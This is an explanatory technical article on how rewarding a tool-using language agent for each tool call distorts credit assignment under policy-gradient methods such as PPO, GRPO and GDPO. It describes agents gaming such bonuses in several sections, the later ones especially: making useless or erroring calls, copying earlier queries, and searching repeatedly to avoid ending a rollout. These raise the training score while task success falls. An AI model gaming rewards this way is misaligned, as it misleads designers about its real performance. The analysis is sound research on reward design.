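# Rewarding an agent for taking a particular action: effects on credit assignment and local optima in policy gradient training

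## Policy gradients, reward shaping and why designers pay for actions

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function chosen by the designer assigns a number to what happened, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high numbers become more frequent. The reward that matters most, such as a point for a correct answer, often comes late and rarely, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. One common method is to reward the agent each time it takes a particular action the designer wants to see, such as calling a search engine or zooming in on part of an image.

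An action bonus is an extra reward that an agent receives for taking a particular action, whatever the action achieves. It can keep an agent practising with a tool it would otherwise stop using. It can also make the agent use the tool on every task, including tasks where the tool does harm, and continue after the designer removes the bonus. Both effects result from how common training algorithms use rewards to change behaviour.

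### Policies, returns and advantages

An agent picks actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in each situation, or state. At each step, the agent observes the current state, selects an action from its policy, moves to a new state and receives a reward (Devidze, 2024, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). For a language model, the state is the text so far, including any tool output. An action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), but it can also be defined more coarsely as a whole turn, such as a search query.

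One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. The return is the total reward from a given point in the rollout to its end, and many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the standard definitions of three further quantities:

- V(s), the value of a state, is the expected return when the policy carries on from s.
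- Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage: how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same state.

If a policy answers a question correctly 50% of the time overall and 70% of the time when it begins with a search, then searching first has an advantage of 0.2 on that question.

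The algorithm must estimate these advantages from a sequence of actions and, often, a single reward at the end. Determining which actions led to that reward is called the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem in language models and describes agents that take anywhere from 10 to more than 100 turns before receiving a single reward for success or failure. If an algorithm gives the whole rollout one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

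### The policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ (the weights of a neural network) in the direction that raises expected return. In the notation above, that direction is

g = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and E is an average over rollouts. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, and the advantage is its multiplier. Actions that did better than the policy's average in that state become more likely and actions that did worse become less likely.

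Subtracting the value V(s) leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, because V(s) does not depend on the action taken, but it greatly reduces the noise. Without it, if all rewards are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled action, and only the differences between these pushes show which actions are better. The formula also averages only over actions that the policy took, so the algorithm gets hardly any evidence about an action whose probability is near zero.

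The true advantage is unknown, and much of the difference between algorithms is in how they estimate it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. The simplest estimate of the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward for the step, V is the critic's prediction, and s and s′ are the states before and after the action. The action gets credit when this is positive, meaning the step turned out better than the critic predicted. Implementations commonly blend this one-step estimate with longer ones that rely more on the later rewards the agent actually received. PPO also clips the update, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in one round. On seven simulated robotics tasks,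 the average normalised score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. A critic for a language model is usually another model of comparable size, and it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when the only reward comes at the last. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight rollouts on a question succeed, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A search call in the middle of a successful answer therefore gets +0.58 whether it supplied the key fact or returned useless results that the model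 ignored, and only comparison across many rollouts can separate the two cases. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reliance on comparison is why GRPO is often run with far more samples per prompt than related algorithms; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

### What a designer can pay for

Reward shaping adds a term F to the original reward R, so the agent trains on R + F. Designers usually do this because R is so sparse that an agent trained on it alone may never learn (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*). The effect of shaping depends heavily on what F rewards.

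A designer who rewards only results uses the task reward, meaning the reward for what the designer wants, and adds no shaping term F. *Search-R1* (2025), a method for teaching language models to use a search engine, takes this approach. Its reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference.

Designers can also reward an agent for reaching certain states, such as a square closer to the exit of a maze. *SIGHT* (2026), a method for training language agents to search, gives a reward of 0.2 when the evidence that the model has extracted from its search results contains the correct answer, even if the model's final answer is wrong. Rewarding states can teach the wrong behaviour. Forbes and colleagues describe a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. But Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under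 Reward Transformations* that one form of state reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

The remaining option is to reward the action itself. In the first training stage of *R1-Searcher* (2025), the model earns reward for invoking retrieval and for correct formatting, but not for a correct answer. The second stage replaces the retrieval reward with a reward for the answer. Among the methods in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), ReZero has a "retry reward" that grows with the number of retries, and Pangu DeepDiver rewards extra search calls. *SIGHT* adds 0.1 for searching, but only when the answer is at least partly right, and this conditional bonus has different properties from a flat one.

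Rewarding an action is practical because it is easy to check whether the agent took it. A program can detect a search call by looking for a tag in the text, but judging whether the call helped requires a model of what would have happened without it.

### An agent with a search tool

Take an agent that answers questions and may call a search tool before answering. On some questions the model lacks a fact and search supplies it. On others it already knows the answer, and the results distract it or mislead it. Suppose the rates are these:

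| Kind of question | Share | Success without search | Success with search | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search helps | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Search hurts | 70% | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The outcome gap is the expected task reward from taking the action in a given situation minus the expected task reward from not taking it. An agent that never searches succeeds on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 65% of questions. One that always searches gets 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 63%. One that searches only where it helps gets 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 77%. (All of these are calculations from assumed rates and do not describe any real system.)

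Both rows of the table, harmful calls and missed chances, have counterparts in real models. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examines models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. Training mostly reduced the errors that the tool caused on questions the model could already solve, and did less to help the tool correct the model's failures. The researchers inspected 370 persistent failures by hand, and in 271 of them the model never called the tool.

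Now suppose training has just begun and the agent cannot tell the two kinds of question apart, so it searches with the same probability p on all of them. The average outcome gap is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.02. Overall success is therefore 0.65 − 0.02p, which is highest when the agent stops searching.

The policy gradient will push the agent toward never searching. Let a single parameter θ set the probability of searching, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and let G be the average return from searching minus the average return from not searching. Searching has advantage (1 − p)G, because the policy's average already includes the searches it makes, and not searching has advantage −pG. Weighting each action's term in the policy gradient formula by how often the action occurs gives an expected gradient of p(1 − p)G. With G = −0.02, this is negative at every p between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, the useful searches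 contribute +0.03 and the harmful ones −0.035, and because one parameter governs both, the expected update depends only on their sum, −0.005.

As p falls, the agent gets less evidence about when to search. At p = 0.01, the factor p(1 − p) is about a twenty-fifth of its value at p = 0.5, and a batch of 500 rollouts contains about five searches, one or two of them on questions where search helps. The agent would have to learn which questions to search on from those few searches. It settles at 65%, 12 points below what it could reach with the same tool.

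Unlike this simple model, a real network can start to separate the kinds of question while the overall search rate is still falling, and the outcome depends on which process is faster. A modest separation is enough, because searching beats never searching once the agent searches more than 7/6 (about 1.17) times as often on questions where it helps as on questions where it hurts. A gap of −0.02 is also small compared with the noise in right-or-wrong rewards. It would take roughly 4,600 rollouts with search and 4,600 without for the difference to be two standard errors from zero. With these numbers, the search rate would fall slowly, and chance could raise it for a while. An agent that still uses its tool badly starts with a much larger negative gap, and its search rate falls much faster.

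### The learning trap

In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, two operations for answering visual questions, zooming in on an image and selecting frames from a video. They found what they call a "learning trap", which has two causes that reinforce each other. The model is bad at the new operations, so it fails more often when it uses them than when it reasons in text. Many training questions also don't need the operations, so the model can fall back on text and still earn reward.

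Before any training, the model used the visual operations in 20.2% of rollouts. Of those rollouts, 40.6% hit an execution error and 36.2% ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy was therefore 23.2%, compared with 49.5% when the model reasoned in text alone. The model chose when to use the operations and may have chosen them for harder questions, so this 26-point difference is not strictly an outcome gap. But a policy gradient algorithm learns from the rollouts it samples, and when reinforcement learning started from this model, its use of the operations fell from about 20% to zero.

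Su and colleagues first taught the model to use visual operations by fine-tuning it on 7,500 worked examples, 5,500 of which included them, and then trained it with GRPO. When they rewarded only correctness, the share of rollouts using the operations still fell from about 0.55 to 0 in 240 gradient steps.

To keep the model using visual operations, Su and colleagues added a bonus when training the fine-tuned model. On each question, the algorithm measures what fraction of the model's rollouts used a visual operation. If the fraction is below a threshold of 0.3, every rollout that used one gets a bonus of 0.5 times the shortfall. For example, if the model tries an operation in one of eight rollouts, that rollout gets 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or just under 0.09. Above the threshold the bonus is zero, and each operation after the first in a rollout incurs a penalty of 0.05. With this scheme, the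 usage rate fell for about 50 steps, stayed flat for about 150, and then climbed to around 80%. A bonus that vanishes at 30% cannot explain a rate of 80%, so most of the rise must have happened because the operations had begun to help the model answer correctly. The bonus seems to have kept the model practising until that point. It apparently could not do so without the fine-tuning. Visual operations also disappeared in a run that started from the model before fine-tuning, and that run seems to have included the bonus, because Su and colleagues list it separately from the run without one.

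The bonus produced a moderate gain, averaging 2.5 percentage points across four benchmarks. On V*, a test of fine visual detail, the model with the bonus scored 84.3 and the model without it scored 81.1. The model without the bonus also improved during training, even as it stopped using visual operations, so a rising score is not evidence that an agent has escaped the local optimum.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another visual agent, which had already learned to call a tool for locating and cropping objects. Its tool use fell from around 20% early in training to near 2% by step 80, while its accuracy on a test of spatial reasoning rose to 59.2%. The same thing happened on a dataset five times larger. This result alone doesn't show whether the agent abandoned a tool that would have helped it or rightly discarded one of little use. The Pixel Reasoner comparison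 is more informative because it includes a model that kept using its tool and ended up performing better.

Training does not always eliminate tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model that had learned tool use from examples went from less than one executable call per rollout to about one during reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle, and its accuracy improved. This is consistent with the search example. If the average gap is positive at the start, because the tool is reliable or most tasks need it, the gradient increases tool use and the designer does not need to keep it from disappearing.

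A designer is tempted to add a bonus for tool calls when the gap starts out negative but there is reason to think the agent could learn to use the tool well. In the search example, any flat bonus above 0.02 per call makes the average gap positive, so the agent keeps searching and gathers the experience from which it could learn to tell the questions apart. In Pixel Reasoner, the bonus was small and shut itself off, but one version of the model, trained without examples of recovering from a failed operation, still collected it without making useful calls. It issued operations that returned error messages, ignored the messages, worked out the answer from text, and received both the bonus and the reward for being correct.

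## How an action bonus changes the credit given to good and bad uses

A flat bonus adds the same amount to every use of an action, whether the use helps or harms. In the search example, a bonus of 0.3 per call is large enough to give harmful searches a net positive reward, so training makes them more frequent along with the useful ones.

### The gradient for a single decision

Take one question, on which the agent searches with probability p. Without a bonus, the gradient on θ, the raw score (or logit) that sets p, is p(1 − p) times the outcome gap g. A bonus b for each search raises the average return from searching by b and leaves the return from not searching unchanged. The gradient of the expected shaped reward J is therefore

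∂J/∂θ = p(1 − p)(g + b)

The factor p(1 − p) is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of g + b decides whether searching becomes more or less likely. At p = 0.5, a bonus of 0.3 has this effect:

| Kind of question | Outcome gap | Gap plus bonus | Gradient without bonus | Gradient with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search helps | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.100 | +0.175 |
| Search hurts | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.050 | +0.025 |

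A more accurate critic would not help, because the algorithm is already assigning credit correctly for a shaped reward that favours the harmful search. On a question where search hurts, the expected shaped reward before the decision is 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.3) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. Searching earns the 0.3 bonus immediately and an expected 0.6 from the answer, for a total of 0.9, so its true advantage under the shaped reward is +0.05.

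The bonus term, p(1 − p)b, doesn't depend on whether a search helped, and the task reward still separates good searches from bad ones. Their advantages differ by 0.6, as they did without the bonus. But both advantages are now positive, so training reinforces both kinds of search. Without the bonus, bad searches had a negative advantage, and training discouraged them.

The remaining difference affects how quickly each kind of search becomes more common. Suppose the agent has a separate logit for each kind of question, starts with a search probability of p = 0.5 for both, and learns in very small steps. Useful searches increase faster at first, and success rises from 64% to nearly 66%. Then harmful searches catch up, and success falls towards 63%, the rate for an agent that always searches. Without the bonus, the same agent would approach 77%.

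### How often to call and when to call

In a network, the logits for different kinds of question share weights. Many weights affect searching on all questions, while others respond to features of the question. A small model with one weight of each type shows how the bonus affects them. Suppose the logit is θ = w + vx, where the feature x is +0.7 on the 30% of questions where search helps and −0.3 on the other 70%, so that x averages to zero. Changing w changes how often the agent searches, while changing v moves searches from one kind of question to the other without changing the average logit.

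With both weights at zero, p is 0.5 on every question. The gradient on w is 0.25 times the average of g + b, and the gradient on v is 0.25 times the average of x(g + b):

| Weight | No bonus | Bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| w (how often to call) | −0.005 | +0.07 |
| v (when to call) | +0.0315 | +0.0315 |

The bonus contributes nothing to the gradient on v, because there it is multiplied by the average of x, which is zero. But it makes the gradient on w the larger of the two. Without the bonus, the gradient on v is about six times as large as the gradient on w, and a small training step lowers the logit on questions where search hurts. With the bonus, the gradient on w is more than twice as large as the gradient on v, and the same step raises the logit on both kinds of question, because the general increase outweighs what the agent is still learning about when to search.

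This clean split holds only while p is the same on all questions. Suppose training has reached p = 0.9 on questions where search helps and p = 0.7 on questions where it hurts. A flat bonus now raises p faster on the questions where search hurts, because p is further from 1 there. The task reward raises v by 0.0164 and the bonus lowers it by 0.0076, which cancels nearly half of the task reward's push toward selective searching.

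*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports that a bonus for tool calls made a computer-use agent call tools more often without improving its success rate. The agent could either operate software through its graphical interface or call tools directly, and it received the bonus regardless of outcome. When trained on 24 tasks, it raised its tool use on spreadsheets from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 steps, but its accuracy on held-out tasks did not change. Between 98% and 100% of the calls executed, but none of the 23 find-and-replace calls and none of the 16 format conversions did what the task needed. The tool server also reported success for calls that changed nothing. With so few working calls, the agent could learn little from the task reward about when a call was worth making.

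A bonus that requires a correct answer can also increase tool calls more than it improves the model's choice of when to make them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* includes a run that gave an extra 0.1 reward to responses that called the tool and answered correctly. Calls increased both on questions the model could already solve and on those it could not, so the tool had more chances to help and to do harm.

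### The safe range, and why it is hard to find

In the search example, the bonus must exceed 0.02, or an agent that cannot yet tell the questions apart will drift towards never searching. It must also stay below 0.2, or harmful searches will earn more reward than not searching. Between these limits, the best policy under the shaped reward is to search only where it helps, which is what the designer wants.

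A bonus inside the range does not guarantee that training finds that policy. With a bonus of 0.1, the gradient on w is +0.02, so harmful searches become more common at first. They decline only once the agent has learned to separate the two kinds of question, and it has to learn this before its search rate gets so close to 1 that the gradient fades. If it never does, it ends up searching on every question and succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 65% if it had abandoned the tool.

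The range is easy to calculate here because the example has only two outcome gaps, both known. In general, a bonus of b turns every gap between −b and 0 into a net gain in reward, so the mildest harm sets the upper limit on the bonus. Suppose the questions where search hurts come in two equal groups, one with a gap of −0.39 and the other with a gap of −0.01. The average gap over all questions is still −0.02, so the agent still needs a bonus above 0.02 to keep searching. But any bonus above 0.01 gives the mildly harmful searches a net gain, so no bonus can keep the agent searching without also encouraging them. If some searches are useless, with a gap of exactly zero, any bonus will encourage them.

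Measuring the gap to within 0.05 (two standard errors) takes about 640 rollouts with search and 640 without, at the success rates assumed for questions where search hurts. The designer would have to repeat this for each kind of question, without knowing in advance what the kinds are. The measurements also go out of date during training, because the gap rises as the agent learns to write better queries and falls as it learns to answer more questions unaided. *ToolVision* (2026), a method for training models to use visual tools, is based on the view that a useful incentive must depend on both the question and the model in training. It compares the model's results with and without tools before reinforcement learning begins.

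### Credit for a whole rollout

So far, each search has received its own credit. GRPO instead gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a redundant search in a successful rollout gets as much credit as the search that found the missing fact.

The errors average out over many rollouts. Some rollouts on the same question will leave out the redundant searches, still succeed, and receive the same advantage, so the expected push on a redundant search is zero, which matches its outcome gap. The task reward therefore does not discourage redundant searches, and a small bonus is enough to make the agent favour them.

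The credit is noisy before it is averaged. *ToolSearcher* (2026), which trains models to select tools from large collections, adds together rewards for the answer, for retrieving the right documents and for limiting the number of calls. The paper states that giving this combined reward to every token produces inaccurate and noisy learning signals. An action bonus adds the same kind of noise, because when a rollout earns the bonus, the credit goes to all the text around the search call as well as the call itself, including a wrong final answer.

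Credit earned on one kind of task can also spread to another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from a Python interpreter. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one run, every factual training question, but no mathematics question, carried a tag that looked like a web index entry. Adding the tag to mathematics questions from the GSM8K test set raised the model's search rate on them from 0.9% to 40.1%.

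The model had learned to search in response to the tag, although the tag did not indicate whether search was needed. Accuracy on those questions was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so the extra searches did little visible harm. A reward based on the final answer would only weakly discourage them.

The size of the effect depended on the cue and the tool. Yang and colleagues found that a different cue, an instruction about answer format, had a substantial effect when at least 80% of the cued training questions were factual, but almost none at 70%. Placing cues that suggested code on mathematics questions led to little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions, possibly because the model barely improved at mathematics during training. Penalizing each call that another model judged unnecessary reduced the search rate on the cued mathematics questions to 0.3% or less. Each condition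 had a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

None of these runs included an action bonus, but they show that an agent can extend a habit of using a tool to tasks where doing so never earned it any reward. In the two-weight model above, v responded to a feature that separated useful searches from harmful ones, but a real network may assign the same credit to a feature that only happened to accompany the useful ones.

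### Why GRPO can enlarge a small bonus

Under GRPO, even a tiny bonus meant only to break ties can compete with the task reward, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group.

Suppose the agent fails a question in all eight rollouts and calls the tool in four of them. Without a bonus, all eight rewards are zero and so are the advantages. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these "zero-variance prompts", since they contribute no gradient. With a bonus of b, four rollouts receive b and four receive zero. The mean is b/2 and the standard deviation is also b/2. The advantages are therefore

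(b − b/2) / (b/2) = +1 with a call, and (0 − b/2) / (b/2) = −1 without

The bonus has cancelled. It makes no difference whether the designer paid 0.1 or 0.001.

Two conventions affect the exact figures. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of rollouts and adds a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero. If ε is one millionth, a bonus of 0.001 gives advantages of ±0.998. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give about ±0.94. With either divisor, the size of the bonus has little effect on the advantages until it is nearly as small as ε.

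The same cancellation happens when all eight rollouts succeed, and an uneven split makes the advantages larger:

| Eight rollouts with the same task reward | Advantage with a call | Advantage without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Any split, no bonus | 0 | 0 |
| Four call the tool | +1 | −1 |
| One calls the tool | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Seven call the tool | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight rollouts fail and only one searched, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get among seven failures. If all eight succeed and seven searched, the one that skipped the unnecessary search gets −2.65.

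In groups with both successes and failures, a tiny bonus has almost no effect, because the task reward causes nearly all of the variation. On a question where search hurts, the standard deviation of the task reward at p = 0.5 is about 0.46, so normalisation turns the gap of −0.2 into roughly −0.44. In a uniform group, where all outcomes are identical, four calls give a gap of +2 between calling and not calling. If the mixed groups keep an average gap of −0.44, the average update favours searching once about one group in five is uniform, however small the bonus. Uniform groups are common on very easy and very hard questions. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, they make up about 92% of groups of eight. The safe range of 0.02 to 0.2 applied to advantages measured in units of reward, so a designer using GRPO cannot rely on it.

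Work on other kinds of reward has found the same amplification. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that the division scales very small differences between responses up to order one. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the output when the reward came from a learned, and therefore noisy, scoring model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the normalised gradient has a lower bound that rises as the variation in reward on a prompt falls.

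The closest experiment to the case of eight failures comes from Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. He trained language models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks of up to 50 steps, and added a small reward for improvements in how well the model predicted its next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, most of the variation came from this extra reward. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in those groups were between 7 and 9 in all three cases, with no trend, and the success rate ended at 1% or below. (They could exceed 2.65 because the software normalised over individual steps, up to 200 at a time.)

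When Wang kept the prediction reward but subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the model finished at 51.6%. Without the prediction reward, models reached 49.5% with the division and 52.6% without it. So the prediction reward severely hurt performance with the division and had no measurable benefit without it. The study is limited as evidence about action bonuses because it rewarded predictions, most of its comparisons rest on one training run each, and a penalty for invalid actions also added variation to the failed groups. But it does confirm that shrinking the coefficient tenfold can leave the advantages unchanged.

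Two popular variants of GRPO alter this step. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. Without the division, the advantages in the eight-failure case become ±b/2, and a bonus of 0.001 is negligible again. DAPO discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward. This prevents the problem only if the filter uses the task reward alone, because a bonus makes the total rewards differ. Wang tested a filter that removed every all-failure group and kept the division. It prevented the collapse, but success ended at 39.6%, about ten points below the run without the prediction reward. Another option is to add the bonus after normalisation, as *Screenshots or Tools?* did, so that the standard deviation no longer rescales it. In that experiment, however, the calls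 it encouraged were still no better.

### Normalising each reward separately

The division can also hide differences between combinations of rewards that a designer has added together. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one rollout earns nothing, the other gets a normalised advantage of about 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes that normalisation in groups of two keeps only the sign of the difference in total reward. In larger groups the size of the differences matters too, but *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that combinations with the same weighted total still receive the same advantage.

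GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) normalises each reward within the group before adding them. For a task reward and an action bonus, the advantage becomes

A = A_task + c · A_bonus

where c is a weight chosen by the designer. A final step rescales all the advantages in the training batch together. In the two-rollout example, earning both rewards now gives 1.41 and earning one gives 0.71.

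Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. They trained each model five times and tested it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, with these average results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
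| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The result without division by the standard deviation suggests that removing it is not a general fix. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the division may have given the format reward weight that it otherwise lacked. Amplifying a small reward is useful when the designer wants the rewarded behaviour for its own sake, as with format, but a tool call is worth having only when it improves the outcome.

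A second experiment rewarded correct mathematical answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GRPO lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 29.8% to 23.1%, while GDPO kept it at 29.4%. Both methods nearly maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. On a larger model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit under either method, and the change became clear only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to optimise the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty. Calling a tool is easier than getting the right answer, so a model is likely to favour an action bonus in the same way.

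GDPO restores some control over an action bonus but introduces a new risk. In the group of eight failures, the advantages before the final rescaling are +c and −c, so lowering the weight c reduces the push towards the action. Lowering the bonus per call has no effect, because normalisation removes the change. The risk is in mixed groups, where the bonus now also has full weight. On a question where search hurts, with four calls in the group, the task reward contributes about −0.44 to the difference in advantage between searching and not searching, and the bonus contributes 2c. Any c above about 0.22 therefore favours the harmful search, and equal weights give a difference of about +1.56. In the same group, ordinary GRPO with a summed bonus of 0.1 would give about −0.22 and still discourage the search.

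Verma (2026) reports a possible example of this in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. He trained a search agent with rewards for correctness and for grounding answers in the retrieved text, and with penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed calls. He then tried four versions of his own method, which he also calls GDPO, for normalising each of these components separately. None of them beat his earlier combined reward. Verma thinks this is because correctness lost its priority, since after normalisation it counted for no more than the other components. He adds that the components were correlated, so their gradients partly cancelled. The evidence is thin because one version crashed and another ran out of memory.

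Wang also tried normalising the prediction reward separately and capping its contribution. The models no longer collapsed, but two runs scored 27.9% and 32.1% in the final evaluation, compared with 41% to 49% for models trained without the prediction reward.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, gives another reason to avoid a shared standard deviation. When two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, their sum can vary little within a group, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns noise into large advantages. Harmful tool calls create this pattern because rollouts that collect the bonus are more likely to miss the task reward. Separate normalisation removes this problem but does not identify which call in a rollout was useful. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that GDPO adds up the rewards from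 individual turns before normalising them.

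## Why the rewarded action multiplies while the training score rises

In the calculations so far, the agent decided once whether to search and could receive the bonus only once. Most agents act over many turns. If every call earns the bonus, the number of calls rises for three reasons: the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly, ending the rollout prevents it from collecting more, and the call that requires the least effort earns the same bonus as a useful one.

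### Repeated payouts and delayed endings

Suppose each search earns 0.05, a correct answer earns 1, and the rollout stops after 30 searches. An agent that searches three times and then answers correctly earns 1 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.15. An agent that searches until the limit and never answers earns 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, so it gets a higher reward than the first agent without finishing the task.

This comparison favours solving the task, because it assumes the answer is certain to be right. If the answer after three searches is right with probability q, answering earns q + 0.15 on average:

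| Chance that the answer is right | Average return from answering | Searches that earn the same with no answer | Bonus per call at which 30 searches earn the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.15 | 23 | 0.037 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 17 | 0.026 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.004 |

An agent that rarely succeeds gives up little expected reward by not answering, so the incentive to keep searching is strongest early in training and on hard questions. A bonus of 0.05 is well within the safe range of 0.02 to 0.2 for a single search, but that range is based on the agent collecting the bonus only once.

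Discounting later rewards weakens the incentive to keep searching but doesn't reliably remove it. With γ = 0.99, 30 searches are worth 1.30, while three searches followed by a correct answer on the fourth turn are worth 1.12. With γ = 0.95, the figures are 0.79 and 1.00, so solving the task earns more. But the same discount cuts the value of a correct answer after 20 searches to 0.36, which penalises the agent on tasks that need many steps.

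Some environments let the agent answer after its last search, so it can collect every bonus and still try the task. Another search then raises the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of success by less than 0.05. Suppose success is 70% after three searches, and each further search lowers it by one percentage point because the extra text distracts the model. Answering after 30 searches earns 0.43 + 1.5 = 1.93 on average, compared with 0.85 for answering after three. Success falls to 43%, which is easier to overlook than a drop to zero.

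Training can reach this behaviour in small steps. For example, four rollouts on one question might all be wrong, with one, two, three and six searches. If their rewards are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. The update makes everything in the six-search rollout more likely. Once six searches are typical, a rollout with six has an advantage near zero, and only rollouts with more searches get a positive advantage.

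The number of searches also grows faster than the probability of searching, because the agent chooses again between searching and answering at every turn. If it searches with probability 0.5 each turn, it averages one search per rollout. At 0.9 it averages 8.6, and at 0.99 it averages nearly 26 of the permitted 30.

### The cheapest call

A program that detects a tool call by its tag gives the same 0.05 reward for any text inside the tag. The model can therefore get the reward by copying its last query, which is easier than working out which fact is missing and how to write a useful query for it.

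Copying an earlier query can even earn more reward than writing a new one. If one in five new queries is malformed and earns nothing, a new query earns 0.04 on average, while a copy of a query that has already worked earns the full 0.05. A new query increases the task reward only to the extent that it improves the final answer. When the agent no longer reaches a final answer, that advantage disappears, and a good new query earns the same as a copy.

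Call counts and execution rates are therefore poor measures of whether an agent has learned to use a tool. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, nearly all the calls ran, but many did nothing the task needed.

### A higher score for a worse agent

Even an agent that can search only once per question can earn a higher score while getting worse at the task. In the search example, a bonus of 0.3 ranks the three policies like this:

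| Policy | Success | Average bonus | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 65% | 0 | 0.65 |
| Search only where it helps | 77% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Always search | 63% | 0.30 | 0.93 |

The shaped reward gives the least successful policy the highest score. Someone choosing between saved versions of the model by training score would pick the agent that always searches and lose 14 percentage points in success rate.

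The training curve would not show that success is falling. The agent with a separate logit for each kind of question starts at a shaped reward of 0.79, made up of 0.64 task reward and 0.15 bonus. Training in small steps raises the total steadily to 0.93, even while success falls from its peak to 63%. Over the whole run, the bonus portion rises by 0.15 and the task reward falls by 0.01.

A smaller bonus corrects only part of the ranking. With a bonus of 0.1, searching only where it helps scores highest, at 0.80, but always searching (0.73) still outscores never searching (0.65). An agent that drifts from never searching to always searching therefore gets a higher training score even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

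### What happened in training

This problem predates language models. In their 1999 paper on reward shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell describe a soccer-playing robot trained by David Andre and Astro Teller, who rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The paper cites a personal communication for this example and gives no measurements, but the example shows all three parts of the problem. The robot could touch the ball again at once, moving play along would have interrupted the touches, and a tiny contact earned as much reward as a useful one.

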